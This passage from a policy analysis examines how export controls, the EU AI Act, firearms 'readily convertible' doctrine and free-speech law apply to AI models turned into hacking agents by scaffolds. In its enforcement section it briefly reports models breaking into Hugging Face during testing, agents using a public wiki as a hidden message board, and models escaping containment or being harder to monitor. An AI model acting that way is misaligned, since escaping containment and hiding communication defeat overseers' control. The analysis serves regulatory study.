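A low score is harder to interpret, since a better scaffold might raise it. The developer can allow for this by adding a safety margin. With a danger level of 50 per cent and a margin of 10 points, it would treat a model that scored 43 per cent as dangerous but not one that scored 35. METR's example framework also provides for safety margins. A modest margin is probably enough for programming tasks, because recent commercial scaffolds have improved little on simple scaffolds. It might not be enough for a task that depends on a rare, specialised tool.

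A model that fails all ten attempts at an attack could still have a true success rate of up to about 26 per cent, since at that rate ten failures in a row would happen 5 per cent of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even at a true rate of 3 per cent, an attacker who tried a hundred times would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Developers therefore need to test with many attempts and generous budgets, as well as a good scaffold.

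The lower bound is probably closest to the truth for the most capable models, which can write missing tools for themselves. The systemic risk rules are meant to cover these same models.

### The one-third guideline

The original developer is not responsible for everything others do to its model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the "provider" of the modified version, and so legally responsible for it, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the further training uses more than one third of the computing operations used to train the original.

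The European Commission reasons that the original developer of a systemic risk model cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the developer should try to foresee the effects of smaller modifications.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion weights on 100 trillion tokens. The guidelines use the usual estimate of six operations for each weight and token:

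6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁴ = 6 × 10²⁵ operations

The limit for a modifier is one third of this, or 2 × 10²⁵. Other companies could then do the following:

| What the other company does | Further training operations | Share of the original | Provider of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds *mini-swe-agent* | 0 | 0% | No |
| Adds a private scaffold with 250 tools | 0 | 0% | No |
| Trains the model on 10 billion more tokens | 6 × 10²¹ | 0.01% | No |
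| Trains the model on 40 trillion more tokens | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Yes |

As under the American weights rule, running the agent does not count as training, however long it runs. The computing used to run it probably would count if the company kept the agent's records private and then trained the model on them, because the guidelines include computing that produces private training data.

A scaffold's builder therefore stays at zero even if the scaffold turns a harmless chatbot into a capable hacking agent. The guidelines discuss modifying a model separately from integrating it into a larger system, and a scaffold fits much more naturally under integration. A regulator could still argue that this is a significant change in capabilities and that the one-third figure is only an indication, although the Commission's *General FAQ* describes that figure almost as if it were the whole test. Neither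 the guidelines nor the FAQ is binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

Counting operations also misses small modifications with large effects. Ten billion tokens of extra training could be more than enough to teach a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold, and says it may change its approach as the technology develops.

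### What the agent's maker has to do

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission says that the Act's rules for AI systems and its rules for models both apply to them. A company that joins a model to a scaffold and sells the result is normally the provider of an "AI system" and is responsible for that system, while the model's developer remains responsible for the model. A company that makes both, as OpenAI does with Codex, has both sets of duties.

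The Act's duties depend mainly on how a system is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including harmful manipulation and social scoring. It also lists high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. The maker of a high-risk agent will have to manage its risks, keep logs, arrange human oversight and register it in an EU database. The EU has postponed these requirements from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Since August 2026, makers of chatbots and similar systems have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI.

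An agent that repairs a company's software fits none of the Act's listed high-risk uses, although it might also be able to break into a bank. Its maker would have few duties beyond transparency. The model's developer would have to assess the hacking risk. That is reasonable when the model supplies most of the ability, but less so if the agent's maker has added an attack tool that the developer had no reason to expect.

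The developer must give agent makers information about the model's abilities and limits, its acceptable uses and the tools needed to integrate it. An agent maker that finds this information inadequate can complain to the AI Office through a dedicated channel.

A company that builds another developer's model into an agent and sells the agent in the EU counts as the model's provider if the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the places where the model may be used. For a systemic risk model, the company would take on the testing duties even if it had done no training itself.

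### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on sale by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand information, test models, order a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, restrict a model or recall it from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

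The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with systemic risk models had to answer extra questions. Most of the recipients had not already been in informal contact with the office.

The Commission soon had to deal with more urgent incidents involving agents. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face while being tested. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports a complaint by a member of the European Parliament that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. On 11 September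 its spokesman said that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases".

The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. Uuk says the office also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. The agents in the OpenAI cases were the company's own, so it could not blame a scaffold it had no chance to foresee.

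Checking the answers will take technical staff. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The unit gets some help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which by September was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. National authorities, which oversee much of the work on high-risk systems, are further behind. By March only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact.

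Guidance on agents is at an early stage too. The European Commission calls its views on them "only preliminary" and has invited bids for technical help evaluating their safety. In November the scientific panel was still deciding what its first work on evaluations should cover, and the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, discussed agents as a possible topic for future advice.

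## One model and one scaffold under each rule

Suppose a company in California has used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model about as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra. A small trading firm in Chile says it wants an agent to process invoices, but its owner plans to use it to break into a foreign bank. The firm can download *mini-swe-agent*, a scaffold of about a hundred lines of Python.

The firm could get its agent in any of these ways:

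- The company publishes the weights, and the firm runs them on rented chips with *mini-swe-agent*.
- The firm runs *mini-swe-agent* on its own computer and pays for the model's answers over the internet.
- The firm buys a finished agent. The company's program runs a similar loop on the firm's computer, but the weights stay on the company's servers.

The table applies each rule to this example. Some of the rules concern missiles or encryption, so their rows show what would happen if a government extended the same approach to AI and kept the usual exclusion for published material.

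| Rule | Item | Exporter | Trigger | Does it catch the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile rule on a drone's best configuration | Model with the best scaffold a buyer could add | Company sending the weights | Ability above a threshold | It identifies the model, but no route needs a licence |
| See-through rule | Finished agent | Company selling it | Controlled part inside | No, because the weights stay on the server |
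| "Specially designed" test | Scaffold | Whoever sends it | Close tie to a controlled item | No |
| De minimis rule | Foreign-made agent with American parts | Its foreign maker | Controlled American share above 25 per cent | No |
| Open encryption interface | Model with a slot for tools | Company sending the model | Slot designed for customers' additions | No, because general-purpose interfaces are exempt |
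| Intrusion software entries | Scaffold or finished agent | Whoever sends it | Special design for directing intrusion software | No |
| Weapons catch-all | Model or finished agent | Company | Knowledge of a weapons use, or official notice | No |
| 4E091, now rescinded | Weights | Company sending them | 10²⁶ training operations | No, by any of these routes |
| November 2026 chip rule | Chips | Chip supplier | Large-scale computing for restricted companies | No, because the firm is Chilean and needs few chips |
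| June 2026 letter | Access to a named model | Company | Any foreign user | Yes, except for downloaded weights, but it stops honest foreign users too |
| China's draft, if the company were Chinese | Model or agent | Company | Model's training, size or rank; agent's steps, agents and tools | Probably not, though the finished agent might need a licence |
| EU AI Act, if the company also sells in the EU | Model, tested with tools | No exporter; the developer is responsible | Systemic risk | Partly: the company must test the model and reduce the risk, but need not screen this buyer |

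Most of the failures occur because no unpublished weights cross a border. If the firm had asked for a private copy, 4E091 would have required a licence, and BIS would normally have refused it to a Chilean company. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, observes that American controls on AI software have been narrow and limited to closed-weight models. Cremean thinks many broader controls would be ineffective, and that this explains why agencies have imposed so few.

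### Free parts and general purposes

The de minimis rule fails because price has so little to do with what an agent can do. Suppose BIS controlled private copies of the model, and a Chilean reseller bought one for $30,000. If the reseller added *mini-swe-agent* and sold the agent at cost, the American share would be 100 per cent. If it bundled the same agent with $120,000 of its own accounting software, the share would fall to

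$30,000 / $150,000 × 100 = 20 per cent

The bundle would then be outside the EAR, even though the agent would be just as capable of attacking a bank. If the weights are published, the model and the scaffold are both free. If the agent is also given away, the American share of its price is zero divided by zero and cannot be calculated.

If the model is on the control list and its entry covers software "specially designed" for it, *mini-swe-agent* would meet the broad criterion of the "specially designed" test, because the scaffold is for use with a controlled item. But its developers built it to compare many companies' models, and their public documentation shows that they had no particular model in mind. The exception for general-purpose parts should therefore exclude it from control, even without considering that it is published.

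Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI explains that models are hard to control with similar tests because a basic learning algorithm has so many uses that it is rarely "required" for a controlled item, even if the finished model is. Officials could look for evidence of purpose in a scaffold, as they can in a model's training data. Prompts and tools written to break into banks would reveal a purpose, but a loop with a single command-line tool would not.

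Brockmann wants governments to explain how they interpret these tests and say which uses of AI should trigger controls, such as fully autonomous weapons. Governments could also list technologies such as facial recognition and extend military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations. These changes would help an exporter of a targeting model decide whether it needed a licence. They would not affect the Chilean firm, which has no military customer and is buying a general-purpose product. A rule broad enough to cover that purchase would also cover ordinary commercial models, causing the disruption Brockmann wants to avoid.

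### After publication

Once the company publishes the weights, American export law has little left to control. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

Access to chips is the most obvious constraint on the Chilean firm, but not a very strict one. If the model has a trillion weights of one byte each, they take up 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Thirteen 80-gigabyte chips could hold them, ignoring the extra memory needed to run the model. The November rule starts at about 750 chips of the type in the earlier example, and it applies only to customers linked to restricted countries.

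Governments could instead end the exclusion for published weights. An article on open-source AI in Just Security objects that developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would destroy open access and do little about domestic misuse. This objection is strong against licensing each download but weaker against a review before publication, like the automatic licence in China's draft, because nobody would have to identify later downloaders. But a review would help only if officials sometimes refused permission to publish.

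### What the seller can know

The catch-all fails partly because its list of forbidden uses covers weapons programmes but not bank robbery. Adding serious cybercrime to the list would fix that, but the rule would still apply only if the company knew what the firm was planning.

Suppose the company has five million foreign customers, of whom 100 are planning attacks, and its sign-up screening flags 90 per cent of the attackers and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 90 attackers and about 5,000 other customers, so fewer than one flagged customer in fifty would be an attacker. A pump manufacturer with twenty foreign buyers can telephone each of them, but a company with millions of users cannot, and the Chilean firm's story about invoices would satisfy most callers anyway.

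The company has a much better chance of noticing the attack once it starts, if it runs the model itself. If an agent meant to process invoices starts scanning a bank's network, the company can see the commands and close the account, which a seller of pumps could not do. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access to models are often best positioned to act, and that governments should abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims.

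A company that is well placed to notice misuse may still not look for it, because monitoring costs money and closing accounts loses customers. The firm could also hide its purpose by splitting the attack across several accounts or models, so that each provider saw only part of it. This is harder with a finished agent, because the company also writes the loop and can record which tools it runs.

### When the answers are the export

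Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* instead treats the information in a model's answers as the export. It reports tests in which the Law Reform Institute, working with a specialist in the ITAR (the American export rules for military items), asked models from four leading American developers about several kinds of weapon. Every model produced information that would probably be controlled for at least one kind of weapon, in response to straightforward questions and without a jailbreak. Nobody built the weapons to check whether the answers were correct, so the tests don't show how useful the information is.

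According to the article, the company running a closed-weight model is the exporter, because it decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. Civil penalties for export violations do not depend on fault, so the company could be liable even if a customer had tricked the model. The exclusion for published information would not always protect the company, because a model can combine scattered public facts into something nobody has published, and it sends each answer to one customer rather than to the public.

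This would avoid the catch-all's problem with knowledge, since the company could be liable without knowing what the customer wanted. But Just Security's article acknowledges that it would put the company in a difficult position. The company cannot reliably classify every answer as it is produced, because classification can take an expert hours and depends on nationality, which the customer can lie about. Refusing every doubtful question would make the model much less useful, and answering them all would risk penalties. The article therefore recommends concentrating on the most sensitive technologies and taking account of what foreign models can already do.

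Controls on answers make sense for weapon designs, where a single answer can contain the dangerous information. They would do little about the Chilean firm's agent, which mostly needs short, uncontrolled commands. Even for exploit code, License Exception ACE would still depend on whether the company knew or had reason to know of the planned break-in. If the firm runs downloaded weights in Chile, the answers do not cross a border. The article leaves open-weight models aside.

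### When is a model "easily modified"?

President Biden's 2023 executive order covered models that "could be easily modified" to perform dangerous tasks, but it did not define how easy the modification had to be. American firearms law has a more developed test. The Gun Control Act of 1968 applies to weapons that can use an explosive to fire a projectile and to those that someone can "readily" convert to do so.

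In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) applied this definition to kits of gun parts that people assemble at home. Some sellers claimed the kits were not firearms, so they did not check buyers' backgrounds or add serial numbers. Police forces and other agencies asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

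In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), seven of the nine Supreme Court justices rejected the argument by manufacturers and hobbyists that the Act could never cover a kit. Their main example was a pistol kit called "Buy Build Shoot". When the ATF tested the kit, someone who had never seen it made a gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and instructions from YouTube. The justices compared this with converting a starter gun, which normally fires blanks but expressly counts as a weapon under the Act. An untrained person can make a starter gun fire bullets in less than an hour. The kit took no more time, skill or special equipment, so the justices counted it as a weapon too.

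According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok*, ATF's rule defines "readily" as fairly or reasonably efficient, quick and easy. The factors include expertise, equipment, expense and how easily someone can get any missing parts. Applied to the Chilean firm, they give the following results:

| Factor | Pistol kit | Model used over the internet | Downloaded weights |
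|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 21 minutes | Probably under an hour | Longer, because the firm has to set up rented chips |
| Skill | Ability to follow a video | Basic programming | Some experience of running servers |
| Equipment | Common tools | Ordinary computer | About thirteen large chips |
| Missing parts | None | Free scaffold | Free scaffold |
| Cost of conversion | Little beyond the kit | Almost nothing | Chip rental |

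Turning a model accessed over the internet into an agent is therefore about as easy as finishing the kit. Converting downloaded weights takes more work, but still far less than building a new model. The finished agent needs no conversion.

However, the model would not meet another requirement of the Gun Control Act. The item must already be a weapon, meaning an instrument of combat, however easily it can be made to fire. Industrial tools that use an explosive to fire a projectile are not covered. A general-purpose model resembles such a tool because most customers want it for ordinary work. A rule based only on ease of conversion would cover nearly every modern model, including many that could never break into a bank.

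A workable definition would therefore have to specify both the dangerous ability and the effort needed to reach it. A regulator could define a model as easily modified if an ordinary programmer, using public software, could make it break into a standard test network within one working day and for no more than $1,000. Other people could repeat this test, as they could ATF's trial with the kit. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168, the budget would pay for five full attempts, although the programmer might have to run them at the same time to finish within the day. The programmer could also spend the same time and money on further training to remove the model's refusals.

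Firearms law offers more ideas for such a test. The justices used the starter gun as a benchmark, and a regulator could name a public scaffold as the benchmark for AI. Anyone who asks ATF to classify an unfinished part must also submit the tools, instructions and marketing material that go with it. A regulator could likewise require a developer to submit its own scaffold and its guides to using tools, so that officials test the model in a set-up at least as good as its customers have.

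The Act also counts a gun's frame or receiver, which holds the firing mechanism, as a firearm even when it is sold alone, but ATF accepts that a separate trigger or barrel is not one. The weights are the closest equivalent to the frame because the other parts of an agent are easy to replace. The justices also allowed ATF to cover some unfinished frames, including one that needed only a few minutes' work to remove plastic tabs and drill holes.

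Some kits need too much work to count as readily convertible weapons, but the Supreme Court did not decide how much work is too much. It compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until no heap remains. AI models also vary in how much work they need. One might break into the test network with *mini-swe-agent*, while another might need a specialised tool that experts had spent months building. Only the first would count as easily modified, but many models would fall between the two.

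The Washington Times (2025) reports that Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority in the firearms ruling but warned that vague limits might lead people to break the law without knowing it. Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented, feared that the same reasoning could let ATF regulate ordinary AR-15 rifles as machine guns because they are fairly easy to convert. The majority called that fear misplaced.

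In August 2026, a federal judge found that the rule violated the constitutional right to bear arms because home gunsmithing was a tradition in colonial America, according to Law360's *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge*. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) reports that the judge barred ATF from enforcing the disputed provisions against the company Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Knighton (2026), in *Frame and Receiver Ruling May Have Ramifications Beyond 'Ghost Guns'*, sees the decision as a challenge to vague terms such as "readily" in other gun laws.

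The complaint about vagueness could help an AI developer, though the right to bear arms probably would not. Fixed limits on time and money would address that complaint better than a list of factors, because a developer could run the test before release. As computing became cheaper, more models would meet the definition without anyone changing the rule. That would be reasonable if attacks had become easier, but the regulator would need to check that the test network still resembled real networks.

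### Would free speech protect the weights or the scaffold?

Any American rule against publishing weights would also have to survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, thinks it usually could. Courts have protected source code in cases such as Bernstein's because programmers read it and use it to explain ideas to one another. Even an expert cannot read a model's billions of weights, and their main use is to make a computer do something. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who says a padlock does not become speech just because handing it to someone may be the best way to explain how it works.

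Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which Rozenshtein wrote with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, extends the argument to a model's answers. Developers design a general-purpose model to produce almost any statement, including ones that neither they nor the user believe, so its answers are not normally any person's expression. The three expect courts to apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires a rule to serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and to restrict no more speech than that purpose requires. Preventing mass-casualty attacks would easily qualify as an important purpose.

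Paradis (2024) disagrees in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. Paradis argues that people choose the writing that goes into a language model, much as an editor compiles an anthology, and that the Supreme Court protects such choices. Paradis also argues that speech doesn't have to be readable in its raw form. A digital photograph is also a list of numbers until software decodes it, and music is protected although it has no literal meaning. Paradis concludes that restrictions on language models should face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and a narrowly tailored rule.

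The two sides also disagree about the scaffold. For Rozenshtein, a hundred lines of readable Python would have a much stronger claim to protection than the weights. Paradis would give the model more protection, because algorithms mostly tell a computer how to do something. Neither view makes the scaffold a good target for controls. If Rozenshtein is right, the government could more easily restrict the weights, which are hard to replace. If Paradis is right, it could more easily restrict the scaffold, but the Chilean firm could rewrite that in an afternoon.

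Paradis argues persuasively that something unreadable can still be speech. But a rule based on whether a model can break into a test network does not depend on the ideas in the model's training data, so intermediate scrutiny seems the better fit. Courts have applied that standard even to source code. In 2001, a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

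Requiring permission before publication raises a further problem, because American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official approval before speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but would still class restrictions on open release or paid access as this kind of prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system before courts decide whether weights are speech. Courts have traditionally looked for short deadlines and prompt review by a judge, which would put little burden on the government and would help a developer whose application had stalled.

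### Removing the ability before release

A developer can also try to make the model less dangerous before distributing it. The developer doesn't need to know who the buyer is, and the change goes with every copy. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. The Next Web reported that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement.

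A small reduction in the test score could still matter in a long attack. Suppose an attack has ten steps, the score is the chance of completing each one, and a single failure ends the attack. If the score falls from 0.905 to 0.81, the chance of success falls from 37 to 12 per cent. But agents can often recover from a mistake. If the agent can retry each failed step once, the chances of success are 91 and 69 per cent, and more retries would narrow the gap further. Retrying helps less if the missing material makes the model fail at the same step every time.

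The buyer may also be able to restore what the developer removed. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn that users can get around an open-weight model's safeguards with further training. Removing knowledge should be harder to reverse than training a model to refuse, because the buyer has to find and teach the missing material. But much of that material is public, and a scaffold with a web search tool could fetch it during an attack without further training.

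Removal is most useful for models that a developer intends to publish. For a hosted model, the developer can keep the knowledge for verified defenders and block other users' attacks as they happen. Moonshot's result suggests that filtering out attack material alone leaves most of the ability intact, probably because hacking relies heavily on general programming skill. Removing much more might also make the model worse at finding and repairing flaws, which many legitimate users need it to do.
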